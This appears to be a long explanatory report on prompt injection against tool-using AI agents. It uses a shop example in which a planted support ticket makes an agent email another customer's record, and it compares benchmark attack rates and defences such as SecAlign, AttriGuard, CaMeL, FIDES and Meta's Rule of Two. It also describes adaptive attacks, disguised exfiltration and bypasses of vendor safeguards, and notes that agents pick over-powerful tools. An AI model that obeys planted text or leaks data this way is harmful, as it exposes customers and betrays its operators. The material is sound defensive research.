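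The browser tests measured how often attacks succeeded with and without safeguards around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. With the model's reasoning switched off, the rate with safeguards was zero across all 129 test environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero for Opus 5 with safeguards, also across 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had therefore already reached zero with safeguards on what appears to be the same test, despite being far easier to hijack without them. Opus 5's improvement shows in its 3.7% rate without safeguards, although Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did better still at 0.93%.

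The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, so the fall from 63% in 100 attempts to 2.0% in 15 doesn't measure progress. TechFeed says Anthropic replaced the older benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. Anthropic developed the new one, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the new benchmark, so the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fair comparison, at least for these attacks.

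OpenAI's tests use an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against Sol's two sister models, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

Anthropic's benchmark ranks them in the opposite order, with Sol the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models, though attackers still succeed against it within 15 attempts 20% of the time. If two careful tests give different answers about which of three closely related models is safest, small differences between models from different developers mean very little. The tenfold gap between Sol and Opus 5 on Anthropic's benchmark is harder to dismiss, but Anthropic helped design the test.

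### Training a model to ignore planted text

Developers can lower these rates by training the model on conversations with conflicting instructions, such as a tool result that contradicts the user, and rewarding it for following the source with higher priority. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, so that the attacks would improve along with the defences.

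SecAlign, a defence from 2025, trains a model with preference optimisation, using pairs of answers to the same input. One answer does the user's task and ignores the planted text, and the other follows the planted text. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. The model also receives untrusted text through a separate input channel.

He et al. tested SecAlign on a small Llama model in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. It reduced the success rates of two standard attacks from 11% and 17% to zero. But without any attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 35% to 24%. A later version from Meta, trained on a much larger Llama model, cut successful attacks from about 20% to 0.8% and raised task completion from 60% to 78%. He et al. attribute most of the increase in task completion to a side effect of training, which is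 that the trained model made far fewer of the small formatting errors that the original often made in its tool calls.

Training adds no overhead when the agent runs, and it protects the model wherever it is deployed. But Ye and colleagues argued that it may protect only against attacks like those in the training examples.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its input. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The model still has to learn or infer what the marks mean, as it does with role markers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting alongside Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detection product.

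Spotlighting made almost no difference in He and colleagues' tests. Averaged over four standard attacks, the success rate rose from 16.9% to 18.3% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 15.5% to 14.1% with Llama 3.3.

Reflection AI got much better results with a short policy in the developer's prompt that told the model to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. On its version of AgentDojo, the policy cut the attack success rate against Inkling 1T, the most vulnerable of 11 models, from 43.4% to 1.1%, and against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 32.5% to 5.2%. Task completion hardly changed for most models.

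However, every attack in that test used the same message, which posed as the user, and Reflection AI warns that the results don't cover attackers who adapt. With the policy, that message succeeded against Reflection's own model, Beam, in at most 0.3% of cases. Gray Swan separately attacked Beam with an automated system that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts worked, but the system could still find a successful injection in most scenarios. Gray Swan used other agent software, so its test doesn't show how much Reflection's policy would have helped.

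A filter that blocks suspected injections, like the classifier in the EchoLeak case, can miss attacks and also block honest messages. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 tickets, of which 100 contain injections, and its filter catches 95% of the injections but wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets. The filter will catch 95 injections, miss 5, and flag 999 honest tickets. If the shop blocks every flagged ticket, most of the tickets it blocks will be honest.

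False alarms were a serious problem in He and colleagues' tests. With Gemini, a filter called PIGuard cut the average attack success rate to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 58% to 35%. A simpler method, called PromptArmor like the security company, uses an ordinary language model to remove injected instructions and leave the rest of the text for the agent. It allowed 0.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 54%.

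### Checking what caused a tool call

He and colleagues' own defence, AttriGuard, examines the agent's proposed action instead of judging whether a text looks malicious. Before the software runs a tool call, AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still make that call if it could not take instructions from the outside text.

They define the influence of outside text on a tool call c as its control effect:

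CE(c) = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H₀)

H is everything in the agent's context window, and H₀ is the same context with tool results that supply only facts. A large value means that instructions in the outside text are causing the call. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, and nobody can separate facts from instructions perfectly, so AttriGuard uses an approximation.

Suppose Nora asks the agent to answer ticket 912, and Mallory's text leads it to request customer 3072's record. AttriGuard has a language model rewrite the ticket, turning anything resembling code into ordinary sentences and commands into reports. For example, an order to send the record becomes a statement that the text contains a request for the record. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons in the text. AttriGuard then reruns the agent's model on the rewritten ticket, keeping the agent's earlier actions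 the same so that an unrelated change of plan doesn't confuse the comparison with the original run.

If the second run proposes the same call, the software executes it. If it proposes the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits Nora's request. If the second run doesn't use the tool, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. In this example, the software should block the request for record 3072 but allow the one for Mallory's own record.

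On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of all four standard attacks to zero with both main models. It roughly tripled the running time, to 32 seconds per task with Gemini and 41 with Llama. CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from reading untrusted text, also reduced attack success to zero but completed far fewer tasks.

AttriGuard gives no mathematical guarantee, because the model in the second run still reads a version of the attacker's text. It would probably also miss a ticket that falsely says a customer's email address has changed, because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts and the false address would look like one.

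### Defences against attackers who adapt

The standard attacks in these tests use fixed templates, but a real attacker can find out which defence a company uses and keep changing the text until an attack works. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues, as evidence that such adaptive attacks easily bypass defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

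He et al. adapted Nasr's attack system to test AttriGuard and its strongest competitors. The system keeps a varied collection of promising attack texts, uses a language model to write new versions, and scores each one by what the agent does. They also gave the system a description of the defence and information about which calls it had blocked. The system could make up to 200 attempts in each of 61 scenarios.

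| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack, within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor (removes instructions) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON (detector) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
| PIGuard (filter) | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor (removes instructions) | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 41.0% |
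| Meta's SecAlign (training) | Llama 3.3 | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 9.8% |

The percentages are shares of scenarios. Part of the increase comes from giving the attacker 200 attempts instead of one, so the table doesn't show how much comes from adaptation. This distinction hardly matters to a company choosing a defence, because an attacker can both retry and adapt. MELON stopped the fixed attack in every scenario, but the adaptive attack succeeded in four out of five.

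AttriGuard did much better than the others, but its designers ran the test and switched to the stricter setting for it. Attacks succeeded in four of the 61 scenarios (6.6%), a sample so small that the true rate could easily be twice as high. Independent researchers may also find attacks that the designers didn't consider.

### When a theft looks like part of the task

A separate experiment suggests that attackers may not need automated search. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a secret token and a rule to send it only to one trusted server. They then asked the agent to summarise a web page with planted text meant to make it send the token elsewhere. The token was fake, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do.

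OpenAI's GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 trials covering ten types of openly worded attack. When Rahman and Kim described the same transfer as a routine technical step, its leak rate rose to 40% across eight variants and reached 100% with the most effective ones. Five of the six models they tested leaked far more often when the transfer was described this way.

The study also tested five paraphrases of one effective attack. A single paraphrase succeeded 52% of the time on average, but an attacker who tried three different ones would succeed about 96% of the time. Inventing a new kind of attack was much harder, and 13 new ideas produced no leaks in 130 trials. So once someone publishes a working attack, others can easily adapt it.

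Removing the agent's confidentiality rule raised the leak rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the transfer as part of the task rather than as a disclosure. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

They then compared defences on a small Llama model with the same set of disguised attacks.

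| Defence | Trials in which the token leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for untrusted text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| List of permitted destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

The first three rates show that SecAlign failed to stop these attacks, but not that it made matters worse, because identical runs could differ by about 13 percentage points. It was properly installed, since it blocked all 20 trials of an ordinary injection that the unprotected model always obeyed. SecAlign was trained on text answers, but this test used an agent with tools, so its protection seems not to have carried over to a new kind of task.

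The two defences that reduced successful attacks to zero work however the attacker words the text. One checks only the destination against a list, and the other keeps the token away from the part of the agent that reads the page. Both results are largely due to how Rahman and Kim built the test. Their agent had one trusted server and made one decision, while the shop's agent has to email thousands of customers.

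Defences that had to recognise an attack or a leak had mixed results. A separate model, asked only whether a page contained instructions to disclose a secret, caught all 80 disguised attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. The researchers treat this as a best case because they had told the model what to look for. Leaks fell to zero when the agent's instructions broadly banned sending the token "in any form", but rose to 48.8% when the instructions listed specific banned actions without that phrase. A filter on outgoing data stopped every encoding its designers had anticipated, but missed one they hadn't thought of.

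Rahman and Kim also tried the disguised attacks on the ChatGPT product, but none succeeded in 48 trials. They can't tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else protected it. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other five models are small, so the experiment is weak evidence of leak rates in current products. It is better evidence that models that rarely leak data under familiar attacks can still leak it often under unfamiliar ones.

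### Can prompt injection be solved?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. SuperAlign reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given a similar warning, arguing that current models can't reliably separate data from instructions. The browser test, in which no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, seems to contradict these warnings.

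The NCSC argues that language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query, so no test can rule out that an untried text will succeed. Some defences have looked perfect until somebody attacked them properly, which supports this view. But the argument doesn't imply a minimum success rate for attacks. A model could remain imperfect and still fail so rarely that few criminals would bother attacking it.

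In a test that Anthropic reported about its own product, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with two added safeguards. One safeguard looks for hidden instructions in incoming text before the model processes it, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the software carries them out. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, this result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. That limit may not apply to real attacks, because attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

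Anthropic reported that adaptive attackers succeeded 1% of the time against Opus 4.5 in the browser, according to a copy of its announcement on OwnYourAI. PYMNTS reports that the company regarded 1% as a meaningful risk and did not consider the problem solved.

Both positions can be right, because a low success rate for attacks doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail. The Opus 5 results are strong evidence that training and filters together can make attacks much less likely to succeed, but weak evidence that they would stop every attack, especially outside the browser, where an attacker with 15 tries still succeeded 2.0% of the time.

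A better test would let outsiders attack finished products, with their safeguards on and no time limit. Gray Swan's latest contest comes closer to this than the Arena did. Reflection AI describes the contest as a three-week public bug bounty for indirect prompt injection against agent software in real use, with large prizes and several leading developers as sponsors.

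## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even well-trained models sometimes follow planted instructions, so the furniture shop also has to limit the damage when its agent does. It can restrict what the agent may read, remove tools once the agent has read text from a stranger, or have ordinary software check where data came from before sending it. These defences don't have to recognise an attack, so Mallory gains little by rewording her ticket.

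### Narrower permissions

Least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the rights its job requires, has been standard advice in computer security since the 1970s. The rule is harder to follow with agents. They are useful because they can handle unexpected jobs, so developers are tempted to give them every tool and a broad credential at the start.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which developers can apply the rule. At the shop, an agent that answers tickets doesn't need to see a tool for exporting the customer list. Its lookup tool could accept only the number of the customer who filed the ticket, and return the order history without the staff notes. If it asks a second agent to book a courier, that agent needs the delivery address but not access to the records.

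Read-only access stops a hijacked agent from cancelling orders, but the agent can still use another tool to leak what it reads, as Willison noted of the Supabase attack.

Issuing credentials for a single task also limits what a hijacked agent can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a permanent agent identity. When Nora opens ticket 912, the shop's software could look up which login filed it, issue a credential for only that customer's record, and cancel the credential when the ticket closes.

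Software can work out what that task needs because the login identifies the customer. But if Nora asks why so many deliveries are late this month, a person or a model has to estimate which records the agent needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that such estimates can be too narrow or too broad. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. The same paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

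Permissions also apply to one system at a time. Nora's agent is allowed to read Omar's record and to email Mallory, and the theft happens when it emails data from that record to Mallory. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing "which specific actions are authorized".

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of abilities. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

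- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property covers changes such as cancelling an order as well as data theft. Under the rule, if an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions or the developer must have another reliable check.

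Meta illustrates this with an assistant that manages an inbox. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or require a person's approval before it writes to anyone new. An agent can also change from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might research a question on the open web, then switch permanently to internal data with outside communication turned off. Planted text from the web may still be in its context window, but the agent can no longer send data out.

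The shop's agent has all three properties, so under this rule Nora would have to approve its emails. The rule is simple enough to apply in a design meeting, but it is coarse, since an email to Omar about his own sofa needs the same approval as an email to Mallory containing Omar's address. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some useful agents badly, such as background processes with nobody around to approve their actions, and that planted text can still put false information in an answer.

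### Six designs for less flexible agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. They instead describe agents that can do less. These designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

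| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to what it finds | Get a different action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing its plan after reading | Alter the contents of a planned call, such as an email's text |
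| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Passing free text to the model that acts | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans using placeholders, and another without tools reads the text | Letting the planner see the text | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs | Departing from the program | Alter the data that the program handles |
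| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Using the request's wording in the answer | Influence the first lookup |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The shop's chatbot might send customers a link to their last order or to the password page. This could resolve many tickets, and Mallory would gain nothing by steering it to a different link. But it couldn't explain to Omar why his sofa is late unless the developers had prepared an action for that. For an assistant that handles email and calendars, they suggest the planning patterns, which leave the agent more freedom.

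### CaMeL: a plan that the ticket can't change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the dual-LLM pattern into a complete system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes its three parts: a privileged model that plans the work, a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

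Suppose Nora asks for an answer to the newest ticket. The privileged model sees her request and the available tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket("newest")
record = read_record(ticket.customer_number)
reply  = ask_quarantined_model("Draft an answer", ticket.text, record)
send_email(ticket.reply_address, reply)
```

The interpreter runs the first line, stores the ticket, and attaches what CaMeL calls capabilities to it, which record where a value came from and who may read it. These work more like labels than like Hardy's capabilities, which gave their holder access to a file. The interpreter then fetches the customer record and labels it too.

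The third line gives both texts to the quarantined model, which returns a draft. If the ticket contains instructions, this model may follow them, but it can only return text. The privileged model never receives the draft, so the text can't cause it to add a line to the program.

Before the last line sends anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function written by a developer. The policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their capabilities.

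The fixed program would not be enough without this last check. Suppose the customer number and the reply address both come from fields on the web form, and Mallory enters Omar's number and her own address. She hasn't injected any instructions, and the program runs as planned, but the draft contains Omar's details and is addressed to Mallory. The interpreter tracks that the draft depends on Omar's record, which only Omar and the staff may read. A policy that checks whether the recipient is one of the message's permitted readers therefore blocks the email.

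CaMeL's tracking can miss some leaks. A program can reveal a secret without copying it, for instance by setting an answer to "no" and changing it to "yes" only if a private record contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the answer stays "no", and a tracker that follows only the lines that ran will treat it as public. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which CaMeL fails to mark a value because the program didn't take a branch. It also notes that nobody has proved CaMeL's tracking sound for the programs it runs.

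### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

Microsoft's FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model choose its next step as it goes. Every piece of data has a two-part label. The first part is integrity, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U) depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. The second is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines data labelled (i₁, R₁) with data labelled (i₂, R₂), the result has

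integrity = T if i₁ and i₂ are both T, otherwise U

readers = R₁ ∩ R₂

FIDES checks two policies before a tool call. The first requires a trusted context for any consequential call, such as a payment. The second applies to calls that send data out, and requires that

recipients ⊆ readers

so everyone who receives the data must have permission to read it. The second policy still helps if the first one fails. If somebody mislabels Mallory's ticket as trusted, she may gain control of the agent, but it still can't email her Omar's record.

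The first policy would stop an ordinary agent almost immediately in most jobs. Once the agent reads a ticket, its context becomes untrusted and the software blocks every later email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or to a second model that has no tools, so it can have an email sent to a trusted address without reading the body.

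Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a ticket is about. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of categories, and record that restriction in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little for an instruction, so the shop might pass it to the planner. Mallory could still make the answer wrong. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature because few of the tasks needed it.

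FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost every outward call after the agent had read private data.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests agents on simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's text where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as in an email (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). A program then checks the accounts to see, for example, whether money has moved.

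Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, running both on GPT-4o with and without the policy checks. The last four columns show the share of user tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
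| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Both zero results depend partly on judgment. AgentDojo's program counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers inspected and excluded them. They excluded such attacks when the software had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action by design, or the planted text had changed only some wording.

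The labels also favoured the defence. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attackers will write. The zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that FIDES would stop every attack on a real system.

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent running under the same policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks, while FIDES with its checks completed about 50%. Some of the loss comes from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 instead raised FIDES's result on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions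 in it, which the first policy is designed to prevent.

He and colleagues, who developed a competing defence called AttriGuard, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. CaMeL got a perfect security score, but it reduced task completion by about 20%. It also used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with about twice as many for AttriGuard.

### Checking whole plans, memories and messages

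CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so it may reject the last step of a long job after the agent has done all the rest. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program starts. It maps the states the program could pass through and searches every path for a rule violation. The shop could require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it sends any email, and to close every ticket it opens or pass it to a person. When a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner as an example and has it write a new program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe programs.

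*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the labels to memory. In its example, an agent stores an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA keeps the stored invoice's original labels and shows the new session's planner only a description of it. Planted text therefore can't return as a developer's instruction, as it did in Unit 42's attack on the travel assistant's memory. On a version of AgentDojo that spans several requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time.

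*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels. With this design, the fake error message in Triedman and colleagues' experiment would arrive as data, separate from the instructions the receiving planner reads.

### One ticket under three arrangements

Suppose Mallory has opened a customer account, number 3071. She logs in and files ticket 912, in which she tells the agent to fetch the record of customer 3072, Omar, and email it to her.

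With no defence, the agent uses a service account that can read all 40,000 records. If the model follows the instructions in Mallory's ticket, the records API returns Omar's record and the email tool sends it to her. She can ask for fifty more records in her next ticket.

With narrow permissions, the shop's software gives the agent a credential for record 3071 only, and the email tool sends only to the address in that record. The model may be just as likely to follow Mallory's instructions, but its request for Omar's record fails. Mallory can still obtain staff notes about herself if the API returns them, and anything about other customers that the agent keeps in a shared memory. She may also get a refund if the agent can issue them.

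Mallory could also use the public web form without logging in and claim to be Omar, and the software may then open Omar's record for her ticket. The answer would go to Omar's address, which protects him as long as the agent can't change it.

Narrow permissions can't accommodate every job, such as comparing this week's complaints with the customers' order histories and then sending each customer an update.

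Information-flow control can allow this job. Mallory and the staff may read her ticket, while Omar and the staff may read his record. A comparison of the two has the readers

{Mallory, staff} ∩ {Omar, staff} = {staff}

so Nora can read it but the software won't email it to Mallory. An update based only on Mallory's ticket and record keeps her among its readers, and the software sends it. If her planted text gets Omar's postcode into her update, the software blocks the email.

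Some information can still get out. The update may include staff notes about Mallory unless the shop labels those separately. If the agent sends a delay notice only when another customer has bought the last sofa, Mallory can infer that purchase from the notice. She can also influence the wording of her own update and perhaps get a refund promise that nobody at the shop agreed to.

By default, FIDES checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. But an image address in the answer on Nora's screen could leak Omar's postcode, so the shop would have to block outside images or check each answer as if it were an outgoing message.

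### How much useful work is lost

Girrens and Wang measured how much SPA's flow checks reduce task completion by running the same system with and without them. The checks cut the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly by rejecting plans that passed outside data to a consequential tool. Many legitimate tasks need to pass data this way. For example, paying a supplier's invoice requires an account number that the supplier wrote.

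AgentDojo may understate the loss. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and helpful outside instructions. An agent that must ignore all outside instructions can't, for example, follow a product's assembly guide.

Agents that operate a screen are even harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a complete program before seeing the screen, with branches for events such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The best results reached 57% of what leading models achieve without the separation.

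*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent approved ways to continue its task after a call is blocked. The agent can ask for a ruling on that one call, run software that removes the secrets, or read the untrusted text in a temporary copy of itself. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed set, and the untrusted text stays out of the main agent's context. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Kravchenko works for a vendor, Archestra, and the team designed one of the two test suites.

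The loss matters less when an agent's tasks are predictable. A support desk handles the same few kinds of ticket every day, so developers can prepare plans and labels for them. A personal assistant gets requests that are harder to predict, and a fall from 84% to 50% there would probably make people switch the protection off.

### Who writes the labels and policies

CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that its guarantees are only as good as those policies. FIDES has more general policies but needs accurate labels. The shop can manage this for three tools, but someone still has to notice when Nora pastes a customer's email into an internal ticket, because the label would wrongly mark the email as staff text.

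*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes deriving the rules from a company's existing written policy, so nobody has to maintain a second set. However, a sentence that a manager understands may be too vague for software to enforce. APPA lets a company start before it has labelled everything. It treats unlabelled data as unknown and blocks it from sensitive calls until approved software has classified it. A forgotten label then causes a blocked email instead of a leak, and staff are much more likely to notice the blocked email.

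*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) offers a way to judge an agent without listing what it may disclose. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys planted text. Only what the real agent reveals beyond what the imaginary one would reveal counts as a leak. Suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar through planted text has learned nothing that an ordinary request wouldn't have revealed. If the planted text also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, the code counts as a leak because the imaginary agent wouldn't have sent it.

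This standard ignores usefulness, as Dongol acknowledges. An agent whose software blocks every call passes perfectly.

### False values that the rules allow

A value inside a plan can be false even when the plan is sound and every recipient is authorised. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of three emails, and one of them makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES still sends the summary because the planner chose the call and the recipient without seeing any untrusted text.

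A false value can do more when the agent operates a computer through its screen. The programs in Foerster and colleagues' system include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, so that the model reading the screen returns the ad's position and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. The attacker supplies a false position for an existing step, without adding one to the program. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm, then built attacks aimed at the weaknesses of both.

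Developers can require the important arguments of a tool call to come from trusted data. For example, the shop should take a customer's email address from the customer's record, not from the ticket. This works only when a trusted copy exists. A new supplier's account number may appear only on the invoice, so someone has to phone the supplier to confirm it before paying. Enforcing the requirement everywhere was also the main cause of SPA's lost tasks.

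### Approving actions out of habit

Several of these designs rely on a person when the software can't decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither measures how often this happens, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had already noticed that many Claude Desktop users choose "Always Allow".

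What the person approves also matters. Dongol analyses an agent that needs approval for each email. The user reads a draft and approves it, but the approval applies to whatever email the agent sends next. Before the agent sends the draft, planted text makes it email private data to an attacker, which uses up the approval. The software then blocks the user's own reply. Having the user approve the exact recipient and text prevents this, except that an attacker who can time the messages precisely may learn whether the secret was identical to the approved reply.

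APPA also ties each approval to one exact call. But Nora still has to read what she approves, and she is more likely to do that if approval requests are rare. With labels, the software can send ordinary answers automatically and request approval only when a message would reach someone who isn't allowed to read its contents. If she answers two hundred tickets and sees only two warnings, each showing the recipient and the data being sent, she has a reason to look at them. This may be the best practical argument for information-flow control in an office that relies on human approval.

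### What is in use

Evidence that companies run full information-flow control around agents with live customer data is hard to find. The results for CaMeL, FIDES, SPA and APPA come from controlled tests. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists CaMeL as peer-reviewed but FIDES as an unrefereed preprint, and advises more caution about systems that enforce rules while an agent runs, because much of that work hasn't been refereed.

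Some products use simpler restrictions. GitHub's lockdown mode keeps strangers' text from the agent, and Invariant sells a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already opened a connected service such as Gmail.

OpenAI's rule resembles what Dongol calls a fence, which withdraws tools once an agent reads untrusted text. He proves that a fence prevents leaks through the withdrawn tools if it covers every tool that planted text could make the agent call, takes effect by the first untrusted read and stays in place. The proof assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance, that each planted instruction triggers a single call, and that the secrets don't affect when the model follows those instructions. Most commercial agents choose their steps as they go, so the proof doesn't cover them, but its timing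 condition is still useful. If an agent reads an email and loses its sending tool two steps later, text planted in the email can trigger the tool in between.

Radware's ZombieAgent attack got around OpenAI's rule because the rule didn't treat ChatGPT's memory as a source of untrusted text.
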